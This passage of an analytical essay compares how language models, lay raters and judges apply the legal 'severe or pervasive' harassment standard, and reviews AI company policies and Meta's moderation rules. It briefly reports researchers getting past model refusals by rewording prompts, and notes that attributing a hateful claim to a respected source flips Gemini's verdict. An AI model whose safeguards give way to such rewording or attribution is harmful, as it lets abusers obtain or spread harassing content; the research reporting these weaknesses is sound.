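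The first study repeated Jaeger's first experiment. The second repeated an experiment by the law professor Roseanna Sommers about a customer who buys something only to earn reward points. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more fully when told that lie. Arbel points out that legal doctrine would predict the opposite.

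| Change in the scenario | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution, not 10% (negligence, 21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost (negligence, 21-point scale) | +1.11, not significant | +4.41 |
| The lie is about points, not the product (importance, 7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about points, not the product (consent, 7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

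On average, the models' ratings shifted in the same direction as people's every time, but by very different amounts. The models also rated consent much lower than people did for either lie the assistant told, at 2.1 and 2.4 compared with 3.7 and 4.7.

In the third study, a company promises a customer that there are no fees and then charges $2.99 under a term in the fine print. Like lay people, all eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent, and lowest on fairness. Five of the eight gave ratings closer to those of lay people than to those of people trained at elite law schools, but with so few models, that could easily be chance.

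Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter than how much it matters, which is a serious limitation for a harm threshold. A model might correctly treat repetition, rank and humiliation as making a remark worse, and put a hundred remarks in the same order as a jury would, but still draw the line in the wrong place. If the threshold is 50 out of 100 and the model doubles every score, it will prohibit everything that people would score at 25 or more. A developer could easily correct a constant error like that by comparing the model's scores with human ratings, but the models' errors varied. They roughly doubled the effect of custom on negligence and cut the effect on consent to about a third, so a correction for one subject might increase the error in another.

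### How many comments before a report

Patel and colleagues asked 500 people 25 questions, including how many inappropriate comments a coworker should make before someone reports them to a supervisor. They asked about half of the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one. They also asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question.

The models' answers did not differ significantly from people's on any of three statistical tests:

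- The first compared how widely the answers were spread. The difference produced a test statistic of only 0.92, compared with 376 for a question about landlords.
- The second compared the whole pattern of answers. For any number of comments, the shares of models and people who gave that number or a lower one differed by at most 8 percentage points.
- The third asked which group tended to give higher numbers. A random model answer was higher than a random human answer with probability 0.52, counting ties as half, where 0.5 would mean no tendency either way.

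Only one other question, about building delays, had no significant difference on all three tests.

This does not prove that models and people give equivalent answers. On the question about building delays, a gap of 14 percentage points was not statistically significant, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference on comments too. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could tolerate and then show that the real one was smaller. The spread of the answers does suggest a difference, since at least half of the models' answers were the same number, while people's answers were typically one comment away from their median.

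The question also does not measure when conduct becomes unlawful. The law encourages employees to report harassment early, because under *Faragher* an employee who unreasonably fails to use the employer's procedures may lose a claim. Someone could sensibly report the second remark and still think ten would not make the workplace abusive. The question describes the comments as inappropriate from the start, whereas the dispute in *Ellison* was over whether Gray's attention was serious at all.

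Models and people differed more on most of the other questions. The overall pattern of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25, although the typical answers were often close. These are some of the larger gaps between the medians:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
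| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test this. A similar tendency in harassment cases would favour employers.

Some of the models' answers may instead come from legal rules. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly all the models answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable, and a federal statute generally gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant it has ordered to leave. The models may have been reproducing figures like these, while people were using their own judgement. There is no such figure for a coworker's comments, which may be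 one reason the models did better on that question.

Uniform answers would let users know what to expect, but they would also hide disagreement. Suppose 55% of people would find one message abusive and 99% would find another abusive. A model that always gives the majority's answer would label both messages "abusive" and give no sign that the first was a close case. Lay people disagree about real harassment cases, so a model that could estimate the split would be more useful than one that gave only the verdict.

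### Which people the models resemble

The same study found that the models' patterns of answers across all 25 questions were slightly closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, was 0.10 for men over women, 0.20 for people aged 45 and over, 0.22 for white respondents and 0.25 for people with at least a bachelor's degree.

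These effects are small. A random set of men's answers would be closer to the models' than a random set of women's about 53% of the time at a *d* of 0.10, and about 57% at a *d* of 0.25. All four leans were highly statistically significant, but effect size is a better guide here because the researchers drew thousands of simulated sets of answers from the same survey, and enough draws can make even a tiny difference significant.

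The lean towards men is the smallest of the four, and the men and women in the survey did not differ significantly on the question about a coworker's comments. Both results are limited evidence against the Ninth Circuit's worry that a neutral observer is really a man. The survey had no question about a letter like Gray's, and a lean averaged over loans, car mileage and building delays is weak evidence of how a model would judge one. A developer would need to compare the model's judgments with those of men and women who had rated actual messages.

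*The Generative Reasonable Person* warns that models go out of date as social norms change, because they learn from text written before the change. A model trained mostly on older attitudes to office banter could be too lenient by current standards.

### Simulated jurors

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) reports a less favourable result. The title refers to an early test in which a model, told to invent a realistic juror, produced the manager from the television comedy *The Office*. In the main study, about 1,200 mock jurors read about a robbery in which one defendant had confessed. Each read one of four versions of the confession, which differed in how directly they pointed to his co-defendant. The jurors then rated from 0 to 10 how much more likely the confession made them to find the co-defendant guilty. The researchers gave three models from 2025 each juror's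 sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and told them to answer as that person.

GPT-4.1 missed the real ratings by 2.52 points on average, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. People differed from their own group's average by 2.03 points, so Harrington and Stillwell conclude that all three models fell short.

That comparison is harsher on the models than it looks, because each model had to predict one person's rating, while 2.03 is the error of someone who already knows the group's average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, predicting one juror's rating from another's would give an error of about 2.9 points. By that measure, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a random juror, Gemini did about as well, and Claude did clearly worse.

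The pattern of the errors is more worrying. When the confession had a blank or "the other person" in place of the co-defendant's name, Claude's average rating was below 2 at every level of education, while people's averages ranged from 5.8 to 6.8. Claude often explained that such a confession did not identify anyone in particular. This may be proper legal caution, but the mock jurors did not react that way. A model that applied the same caution to harassment might dismiss a veiled threat because its wording was ambiguous.

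When the confession named the co-defendant, GPT-4.1 gave a rating of 9 for all 46 simulated black jurors and for all 33 with only a high-school diploma. Harrington and Stillwell see this as the model treating identity as a script. But it also gave a 9 for everyone in two income brackets, so it may have given nearly everybody the same rating. Either explanation is a problem for a developer who hoped to follow *Ellison* by telling a model to answer as a reasonable woman, because the instruction could produce a stereotype or change nothing.

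The study concerned confessions, and newer models may do better. The researchers also improved the results by training a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the mock jurors' answers. They had not yet set aside any answers for testing, so the model may have partly memorised those answers. Still, a developer could try the same approach with people's ratings of abusive messages.

### The sceptics' case

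In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit to help judges interpret legal texts. The two gaps they describe would also matter if a model were used to simulate a reasonable person's view.

One problem is reliability. If small changes to a prompt reverse the answer, the answer is not a trustworthy measurement. Studies of lay judgement give this worry some support. In Arbel's negligence study, telling the models to play particular people reduced their average error on the effect of cost from 5.64 points to 3.30, but raised it on the effect of custom from 3.52 to 4.72. Harrington and Stillwell got past most refusals with small changes such as replacing "juror" with "participant". Chatbot users who want abusive text have a strong reason to look for wording like that.

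The other is an epistemic gap, meaning that a method may not measure what its users think it measures. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare it to asking people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. Even a perfect survey would reveal only what they believed. This objection is weaker for the reasonable person, because what people think is part of what a court wants to know. Researchers can also check a model against real people, as all three studies did, although none tested a harassing message.

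The objection is stronger where the reasonable person is partly an ideal. Arbel accepts that many legal standards depend on both what people think and what they ought to think, and that a model can help only with the first. A court that departs from ordinary opinion should then say so openly, and a developer could do the same. Suppose a model had accurately predicted what Americans thought of the posters in *Rabidue* in 1986. If most saw nothing wrong with them, the prediction would have matched the view of the court's majority. Keith could have accepted the prediction and still dissented, because he thought people's tolerance of such posters was part of the problem.

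## Consistency: how judges and lay people apply the test

In *Rabidue*, three judges read the same evidence and split two to one over how a reasonable person would view it. Measuring how common such splits are requires many people to judge the same facts. Tippett and Williams had lay people judge the facts of 80 harassment cases that federal courts had already decided.

### Eighty cases, judged twice

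The researchers searched a legal database for decisions on whether harassment was severe or pervasive, sampled the results at regular intervals, and kept the cases in which the court had discussed that question. The decisions dated from 1995 to 2019, and nearly all concerned an employer's motion for summary judgment. The researchers shortened the facts in each opinion to about 500 words and left out the law and the outcome.

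They recruited 699 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one case and an instruction like those judges give to juries. The instruction listed what the employee had to prove, including that the conduct was severe or pervasive, but did not mention the *Harris* factors. Each person then rated how severe or pervasive the harassment was, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"), judged, yes or no, whether it met the legal standard, and explained why.

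The courts had dismissed 65% of the cases. Summary judgment is meant only for hopeless claims, so judges ought to dismiss fewer cases than juries would reject. Tippett and Williams counted a case as one that a reasonable jury could accept if at least half of its raters answered yes. Of the 75 cases with four or more raters, 62 (83%) met that standard, but the courts had let only 26 continue. With the requirement lowered to 40% of raters, 67 cases met it.

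Judges and raters agreed more on which cases were worse than on where the threshold lay. Cases that survived in court had an average rating of 71, compared with 53 for those that were dismissed. Each extra point in a case's average rating went with about 13% higher odds of surviving, and ten extra points with about 3.5 times the odds. But a Jotwell reviewer who had the underlying data found that more than 60% of the people who read a dismissed case thought it met the standard.

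The raters also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation of their ratings for a single case averaged 22.7 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, two people who read the same case would differ by about 26 points on average. That is more than the 18-point gap between the average ratings of surviving and dismissed cases.

Personal background explains little of the gap between judges and raters. Women's ratings were within a point of men's after controlling for the case each person read, and political views made no significant difference. People with graduate degrees gave ratings about 8 points higher than people who had not finished college. Since federal judges have graduate degrees, their education should, if anything, have made them more favourable to employees. The courts also did not become noticeably stricter or more lenient over the period.

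### What raters counted and judges discounted

In *Ladd v. Grand Trunk Western Railroad* (2009), a black woman worked as a welder in a department of almost all white men. She said she constantly heard degrading sexual comments and that a colleague had called her a "black bitch". Someone had also taken her shears apart and removed bolts from her grinder. Nearly three quarters of the 15 people who read her case thought it met the standard. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, pointing out that nobody had touched her and that she had experienced only one racial or sexual epithet. It did not think the tampering was dangerous enough to be severe.

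The raters often gave weight to obstacles like these, including missing tools, training or supplies, but many judges treated them as relevant only to a separate discrimination claim, a version of slicing and dicing. This may also explain why cases alleging harassment on several grounds had about 85% lower odds of surviving than sex harassment cases with similar ratings.

Raters also cared about how many harassers and victims there were. In *Benefield v. MStreet Entertainment* (2016), a female chef said that a male supervisor bullied the women in the kitchens. All nine raters found that her case met the standard, but the court set aside other workers' statements as "secondhand", reduced her evidence to four inappropriate comments, and ruled for the employer. Judges in the sample generally agreed that several harassers were worse than one, but they were inconsistent in how they treated evidence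 of other victims.

Raters and judges also differed in how they treated what happened after a complaint. If a man carried on after a warning, raters took this as a sign that his behavior was deliberate. They also saw an employer whose managers ignored complaints as part of the hostile environment. Judges usually considered the employer's response only when deciding whether the employer was liable. The raters' approach seems to fit the test better, since an employee whose complaints are ignored has good reason to find the workplace more hostile.

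Judges also compared each case with earlier decisions, which the raters could not do because each saw only one case. In *Yang v. Lakewood Management* (2013), a man said that someone had put pepper sauce on his head, which dripped into his eye, and that kitchen chemicals had injured his eye another time. Three quarters of raters thought his case met the standard. The court dismissed it, partly by comparing it with an earlier case that a nurse had lost even though a surgeon flicked her on the head and threw human tissue at her leg. Such comparisons should make judges more consistent with one another, but they also spread mistakes to later cases if the earlier decision was too harsh.

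The raters did not side with every employee. In eight cases, fewer than 40% of them answered yes. One of these employees had been told not to wear a beret to work, another had been falsely accused of throwing eggs at a colleague's car, and a third had noticed empty computer folders with names such as "racist jokes and stories". In others, a supervisor had shouted at an employee about poor work, with no apparent connection to race or sex.

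### How far to trust the raters

The Mechanical Turk raters differ from a jury. In this sample, 77% were under 45 and only 36% were women, though the gender imbalance probably matters little because men and women gave such similar ratings. It matters more that the raters did not deliberate, whereas federal jurors have to reach a unanimous verdict. Nobody knows whether discussion would have made the raters more or less sympathetic to employees.

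The judges' own opinions supplied the facts, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A judge who has decided to dismiss a case may leave out details that help the employee, so raters with the full record might have answered yes even more often. But judges at summary judgment must generally accept the employee's version of disputed events. At a trial, jurors would also hear the employer's witnesses and might not believe the employee.

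Each case also received few ratings, 8.5 on average. If 40% of the public would answer yes in some case, four randomly chosen raters would still have about a 52% chance of producing at least two yeses, enough for the case to pass. The result for any one case is therefore unreliable, and the 83% may be somewhat too high. The figure of more than 60% in dismissed cases avoids this problem because it pools the individual answers.

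Jotwell's reviewer also asks whether judges really reason by breaking the evidence into parts or only write their opinions that way. The raters' explanations cannot settle this, because they are not evidence of how judges think. The reviewer then asks what a "reasonable jury" is. If the phrase means most juries, or a jury under ideal conditions, a judge could correctly dismiss a case that some actual jury would have accepted. This is a fair defence of the judges, but a weak one in cases like Benefield's, where every rater said yes.

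### Differences between judges

An employee's chances may also depend on which judge hears the case. Chew and Kelley (2012), in *The Realism of Race in Judicial Decision Making*, analysed 473 opinions on racial harassment from federal trial courts in six circuits between 2002 and 2008. In 89% of them, the judge was ruling on an employer's motion for summary judgment. Chew and Kelley counted a denial of the motion as a success for the employee, who could then go to trial or negotiate a settlement. By this measure, employees succeeded 22.2% of the time.

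| Judge | Success rate, all employees | Success rate, black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 42.2% of 45 cases | 46.9% of 32 cases |
| White | 20.6% of 393 cases | 18.9% of 296 cases |
| Hispanic | 15.6% of 32 cases | 9.5% of 21 cases |

Neither the judge's sex nor the party of the president who had appointed the judge made a significant difference, although party had mattered in Chew and Kelley's earlier study of older cases. Employees' odds of success were about 2.4 times as high before a judge of their own race. White employees succeeded in 28% of their cases before white judges.

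Chew and Kelley suggest that judges differ in how readily they "connect the dots" between events. A black judge who has experienced racial insults may recognise a coded remark that a white colleague would take for clumsy humour. The figures cannot prove this explanation, because each judge decided different cases and the comparison did not adjust for how strong each claim was. The highest success rate also comes from only 45 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 57%.

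The survey by Tippett and Williams avoids the first problem because it compares people who read the same case. Black raters scored the harassment about 8 points higher than white raters. This makes it less likely that the difference between judges comes entirely from the cases they heard. Tippett and Williams also cite Weinberg and Nielsen's study of employment civil rights cases in general, in which white judges granted summary judgment 61% of the time and judges of colour 38%.

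### The argument over screening

The law professors Sandra Sperino and Suja Thomas argue in their book *Unequal* (2017) that judges end too many discrimination cases before trial. Thomas told Ciciora, in the interview *What role do judges play in employment harassment cases?*, that judges grant, at least in part, more than 70% of employers' motions for summary judgment in these cases. She objected that a single judge has to guess what a jury would think without hearing witnesses or debating with colleagues. She also pointed out that federal judges are an elite group in which white men are overrepresented.

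According to *Estimates of Summary Judgment Activity in Fiscal Year 2006* (Cecil and Cort, 2007), a memo by the federal courts' research agency, judges wholly or partly granted 73% of summary judgment motions in employment discrimination cases, compared with 53% in contract cases and 54% in injury and other tort cases. The rate ranged from 48% in one district to 95% in another. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, because a district needed only 16 cases to be included.

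These numbers are old, and they cover all employment discrimination rather than harassment alone. They also describe motions for summary judgment, which many cases never have. CT Employment Law Blog's *federal courts may not be as hostile for employment plaintiffs* (2007) reports a study by the same agency in which 35% of employment discrimination cases led to such a motion. Depending on the district, 9% to 14% of all the cases ended in summary judgment. In another study Cecil worked on, which covered 15,000 civil cases of all kinds, the share with such a motion had stayed at around 19% since 1986. Summary judgment can still affect cases that settle, because an employee who expects to lose the motion will probably accept less money.

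There are good reasons to let judges screen claims. Without screening, an employer might pay to settle a hopeless claim because a trial would cost more. The Supreme Court said in 1986 that summary judgment protects people from claims with no factual basis. A judge also reads far more of the evidence than Tippett and Williams's raters did, knows how other cases came out, and usually gives reasons that an appeals court can check. These arguments justify dismissing the claim about the beret, but they are much weaker reasons to dismiss the welder's claim, which most lay people thought was strong enough.

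Courts could also involve lay people earlier. According to *Employment Discrimination in the U.S. Versus the U.K.* (Thomas, 2025), a judge and two lay members have traditionally decided discrimination claims together in Britain, and judges seldom dismiss a claim before that hearing. The lay members do not have to guess from a written summary what ordinary people would think, and the judge can tell them how courts have treated similar conduct.

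### What an automated judge can agree with

The obvious way for a developer to check how often a model applies "severe or pervasive" correctly is to compare its answers with people's. Disagreement among those people limits how well any model can score.

Suppose three people rate the same abusive message 40, 64 and 85. Their ratings have a standard deviation of 22.5, almost the same as the average within Tippett and Williams's cases. If a model has to give one score, 64 has the lowest average error. It matches the middle rating and is 24 points from the lowest and 21 from the highest, for an average error of 15 points. Further training can't remove this error, because it comes from the raters' disagreement with each other.

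The same limit applies to yes-or-no answers. If three quarters of people would say yes in the welder's case, a model that says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen people would agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The model would only have learned to give the majority's answer, but its developer could truthfully advertise that it agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, which would sound like superhuman judgement.

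Part of the disagreement may come from the rating process rather than from different views of harassment. The survey defined only the two ends of its scale, so two people could take the same view of a case and still write down 64 and 85. One person might also give different ratings on different days. A developer could ask people to rate some messages twice to estimate how much their ratings vary. Describing what a 40 or an 80 looks like could make ratings more consistent, though differences of opinion would remain.

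Those differences make the choice of raters important. Suppose the developer blocks any message with an average rating of 60 or more. The three people's average is 63, so the filter blocks the message. Without the person who gave it 85, the average falls to 52 and the message gets through. Changing the raters has in effect moved the threshold, even though the policy's wording and the cutoff of 60 are the same.

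A large panel does not solve this problem, because someone still has to decide who belongs on it. Suppose 15 of 100 raters are black, and they rate racial harassment 8 points higher than the others do. Their higher ratings raise the panel's average by only 1.2 points. A developer could reasonably choose a threshold that reflects the whole population in this way, or one that gives more weight to the people the abuse targets. A developer who simply averages the labels makes the first choice by default.

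A model's accuracy score can depend heavily on who labeled the test cases. The courts passed 26 of the 75 cases and the lay raters passed 62, so their labels must differ in at least 36. A model that copied the courts perfectly would therefore match the lay raters in at most 39 cases, or 52%. A program that ignored the facts and always answered yes would match the lay raters in 83% of cases and the courts in 35%.

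An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports whose judgement counts as correct and how well a trivial program would do. It would help to test separately whether the model ranks cases by seriousness roughly correctly, since judges and lay people agreed fairly well on that. The developer would then have to choose the cutoff openly, and could send messages near it, or messages that raters disagreed on, to a few people who discuss them before deciding.

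## How current AI policies combine lists and judgement

OpenAI and Anthropic revised their main policies in October 2026. Each company combines prohibitions that hold in every context with instructions that call for judgement. Anthropic's ban on prolonged cruelty towards its own models is closer to the "severe or pervasive" test than anything in the same policy that protects people.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

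OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explained that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, leaving more decisions about tone to the model.

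According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting "firm safety boundaries" and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries are fixed, but weighing consequences requires judgement.

Earlier versions also had fixed limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) contained "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights. Some of these restrict OpenAI rather than the model. In March 2026 OpenAI gave the example of its promise never to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective through system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

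OpenAI also explained in March how the model should use the general aims in the document's preamble. The aims help the model interpret ambiguous passages, but they do not entitle it to ignore an instruction because it thinks society would be better off. Judges often use a statute's purpose in the same way, to choose between two readings of a vague phrase but not to overrule clear words. OpenAI's guidance probably still holds, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice.

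The new version's subsection "consider context carefully" covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's assessment of what people intend and prefer. A model that remembers earlier conversations could detect that a man has already asked for nine messages to his former wife. But in harassment, the person whose view matters most is usually absent from the conversation. The value of care is closer to the courts' approach because it includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

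Care also includes following the relevant social and professional norms, which raises the same problem as *Rabidue*. If demeaning women is normal at a refinery, a model that follows local norms will help to demean them.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. As a precedent, *Meritor* had the same weakness because its facts were extreme. A developer needs examples just above and just below a threshold to teach it to a model.

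### Anthropic's Usage Policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. It applies to users, while a separate document, the company's constitution, covers how Claude should act.

Anthropic's policy groups its main prohibitions under 15 headings and applies them to all users and all uses, but they differ in how much context matters. It bans sexualising minors "including in fictional settings or via roleplay". The ban on disinformation exempts parody, satire and fiction if the user clearly discloses them. Most of the prohibitions on hacking depend on whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and it makes that judgement before the model receives any request.

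Under the policy's harassment rule, users must not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". The rule sets no minimum for seriousness or frequency. Read literally, it covers a user who wants a limerick to embarrass a friend about his parking. But "bully" and "harass" usually suggest something worse or more persistent than one limerick, so whoever applies the policy must decide how much worse. Although the rule looks like an entry on a category list, deciding whether something is harassment takes much the same judgement as deciding whether it is severe or pervasive.

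The target does not need to belong to a protected group, so the policy covers a user who torments a former partner about his stammer. The policy also bans coordinating harassment, which would apply to a ringleader who gets friends to send one message each, but not to forty strangers who independently insult the same woman.

Anthropic allows some uses under certain conditions instead of banning them. If an employer has Claude recommend whether to discipline a worker for harassment, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the worker must be told that AI was involved. These conditions do not apply when the model only applies "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" without exercising judgement about the person. An employer would therefore need the review if it asked Claude whether a worker's messages as a whole were severe or pervasive, but not if it only had Claude count the messages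 that contained a listed slur. Anthropic in effect treats a model's use of a standard as riskier than its use of a rule, at least where someone's job is at stake.

The October revision made some parts of the policy more detailed. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) mentions state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The company already prohibited this under four headings, so it gathered the rules into one section. It also dropped its blanket ban on political campaigns using Claude to target voters personally, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The remaining election rules depend largely on whether someone is deceiving or intimidating people, which takes more judgement than spotting a banned technique.

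Anthropic may respond to a breach with a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. The true error rate could be higher or lower than either figure, because not everyone with a good case appeals, and some people appeal without one. The totals also cover every kind of breach, so they don't give figures for harassment alone.

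### A graded standard for cruelty to models

Anthropic announced on October 8, 2026 that it would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. The ban covers only "extreme cases" in which users are repeatedly cruel with "no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The policy still allows ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing.

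This is a graded standard with a high threshold. It differs from the workplace test in several respects.

| Question | Title VII | Anthropic's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Can one act be enough? | Yes, if it is grave | No, the behaviour must be sustained |
| Can mild acts add up? | Yes, if they are pervasive | Only if they amount to abuse or cruelty |
| Does a good reason for the conduct matter? | It is not a listed factor | Yes, the behaviour must be needless |
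| Whose view decides? | A reasonable person's and the victim's | The policy does not specify |
| What usually follows? | The employer may have to pay | The conversation ends |

"Sustained" is close in meaning to "pervasive", but it has a different effect in Anthropic's rule. Under Title VII, pervasiveness is an alternative to severity, so it lets more claims succeed. Anthropic requires duration as well as cruelty, much as the Supreme Court requires both severity and pervasiveness for harassment in schools, so someone who types one vile paragraph to Claude and leaves has not broken the rule.

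"Needless" has no counterpart among the *Harris* factors and is closer to two of Feinberg's, the value of the conduct and whether the motive is spite. A user who describes tortures to Claude all evening for a horror story has a purpose that someone doing it only to be cruel lacks. But the cruel user can easily invent a purpose, for example by saying that he is testing the model.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not set a precise point at which repeated behaviour becomes prohibited. This matters less than it would in court because the usual penalty is only that the conversation ends. Claude has been able to end persistently abusive conversations since August 2025, and Anthropic says this will remain the main way of enforcing the policy. It has not confirmed whether repeat offenders could lose their accounts. If they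 could, the lack of a precise threshold would be harder to defend.

When Claude ends a conversation because of abuse, it is both the target of the abuse and the judge of it. Ending a conversation is more like leaving a room than winning a lawsuit. People can leave a room without a judge's permission, although no court would let a plaintiff decide her own case.

The policy protects people more than models under the same heading. A user may break the rule by humiliating a person once, but cruelty to Claude breaks it only if it is "sustained and needless". The difference is sensible, since people can plainly suffer and Anthropic has not established that Claude can. Anthropic used those words to keep the ban narrow, and adding them to the line about people would permit a user to send someone one cruel message.

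### How Facebook's rules grew

Facebook started in 2004 without a clear content policy and published its first Community Standards in 2011. The section on hate speech had about 50 words, according to Keydar and colleagues. It called for mutual respect and prohibited users from singling people out by race, religion, sex and several other traits. Moderators had to decide for themselves what counted as singling someone out.

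The section had grown to about 300 words by May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Much of the detail came from the company's internal guidelines for moderators, which it published in April 2018 to show users where it drew the lines. The company defined its terms, added exceptions and listed forbidden comparisons, such as those to insects, bacteria and savages. It also distinguished attacks on people from attacks on ideas. A post calling the followers of a religion idiots breaks the policy, but one calling the religion itself idiotic usually does not.

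Even this long list contains standards. Facebook may remove an attack on a religion's beliefs if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination against believers. Moderators cannot decide that from the words alone, and the company puts such content in a separate section for cases that need more context.

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, loosened the policy by removing several restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender. It also replaced its fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, and stopped searching for less serious breaches, relying on users to report them. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the rules had become "too restrictive and too prone to over-enforcement".

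Meta raised the threshold and cut the hate-speech section to about 1,300 words, but it did not go back to a general standard. The policy is still mainly a list of rules, and some of the new text grants specific permissions. One allows people to curse at men or women in general after a romantic break-up. A moderator applying it looks for a break-up, while a court would also consider how often the person had posted such things and who had to read them.

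### Rules by the millions

Meta relies heavily on machines to apply these rules. Between April and June 2025 it found 87.5% of the hateful content it acted on before any user reported it. In May 2025 it said that it was testing large language models trained on its Community Standards, and that they performed better than people in some policy areas.

Keydar and colleagues argue that written rules become something different when a language model applies them. A word filter applies a rule literally. Older classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, so most of the judgement is still human. A large language model judging a post also draws on what it learned about how people use words from an enormous amount of text, before anyone showed it the policy. It may recognise "global bankers" as a coded reference to Jews although the phrase is on no list, or accept a slur from a member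 of the group that has reclaimed it.

According to Keydar and colleagues, the model combines a vast number of learned patterns, each of which works like a tiny rule for a particular context. They call this "rules by the millions" and propose it as a third category beside rules and standards. The result looks like a judge weighing all the circumstances, but they do not think the model considers competing values as a judge should.

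A small experiment on Google's Gemini illustrates the idea. The prompt defined hate speech as attacking a group, or inciting hatred against it, because of race, religion, sex or a similar trait. The researchers then gave Gemini an antisemitic claim, that Jews own nearly every major television channel in the United States, and changed only its source.

| Source given for the claim | Gemini's verdict | Gemini's explanation |
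|---|---|---|
| None | Hate speech | It promotes a conspiracy theory that can incite hatred |
| *The New York Times* | Not hate speech | It makes a claim about ownership without expressing hatred |
| Steve Bannon, the political strategist | Hate speech | It promotes an antisemitic trope |

Nothing in the definition makes the source relevant, so Gemini must have used something it had learned elsewhere, perhaps the reputations of the newspaper and the strategist. A human moderator might do the same, assuming that a newspaper is reporting and a political operator is campaigning. Gemini named a category each time but did not explain why the source changed the answer. All three versions make a claim about ownership and repeat the trope, so either of its explanations would fit any of them.

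The pattern would also be easy to exploit. Anyone who wanted to spread the claim could attribute it to a respected newspaper, and the attribution might also make it more persuasive.

### Whether a list stays a list

A policy behaves as a list if facts it leaves out don't affect the verdict. A tester can check this with pairs of posts that differ only in such a fact. Some verdicts will change by chance, so the tester should also submit identical pairs. If, in a hypothetical test, a model gives different verdicts on 3% of identical pairs and 12% of pairs that differ only in their source, the source accounts for roughly nine percentage points of the disagreement.

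Gemini seems to fail this test, but the experiment is too weak to support the argument. It reports three verdicts on one claim, and the definition Gemini received was a single sentence, much closer to Facebook's 2011 policy than to its 2024 policy. The experiment shows that a language model can apply a standard the way people do. To show that a model turns detailed rules into a standard, Keydar and colleagues would have had to give Gemini the detailed rules. If those rules had explicitly covered claims about Jewish control of the media and told Gemini to ignore the source, it might well have given the same verdict all three times.

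They accept that developers can make a model more literal by training it on many examples of strict rule-following, but warn that this makes it less sensitive to context, and sensitivity to context was the reason for using a language model. How strictly a model follows a list is therefore partly the developer's choice. With ordinary prompting, a model will probably treat a post that compares people to cockroaches as the list requires, and use its own judgement on coded language that the list never mentions. When it judges coded language, the listed items serve as examples of what the developer dislikes.

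The phrase "rules by the millions" is less convincing. People can follow a rule because they can find out in advance what triggers it. Nobody can look up the patterns inside a language model, so they do not work as rules for a user who wants to know whether a joke will be allowed.

A model's judgements are still somewhat like rules, which in Kaplow's terms get their content before anyone acts. If a developer keeps a model and its settings fixed and removes the randomness from its answers, its verdict on every possible post is settled before anyone writes one. Users cannot read these verdicts in advance, but an auditor can discover many of them by submitting thousands of test posts. An auditor could not test a judge this way, because the judge would get tired and remember the earlier cases.

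Regular audits of moderation systems are the most useful of Keydar and colleagues' recommendations, because an audit could find that a model favours certain sources, or flags posts from minority communities too often, even if nobody could explain why. Keydar and colleagues want independent regulators with technical expertise to require these audits and publish the results. They also want users to have stronger rights of appeal, the public to be more aware of the gap between written policies and their enforcement, engineers to help write the policies, and legal scholars to rethink the distinction between rules and standards.

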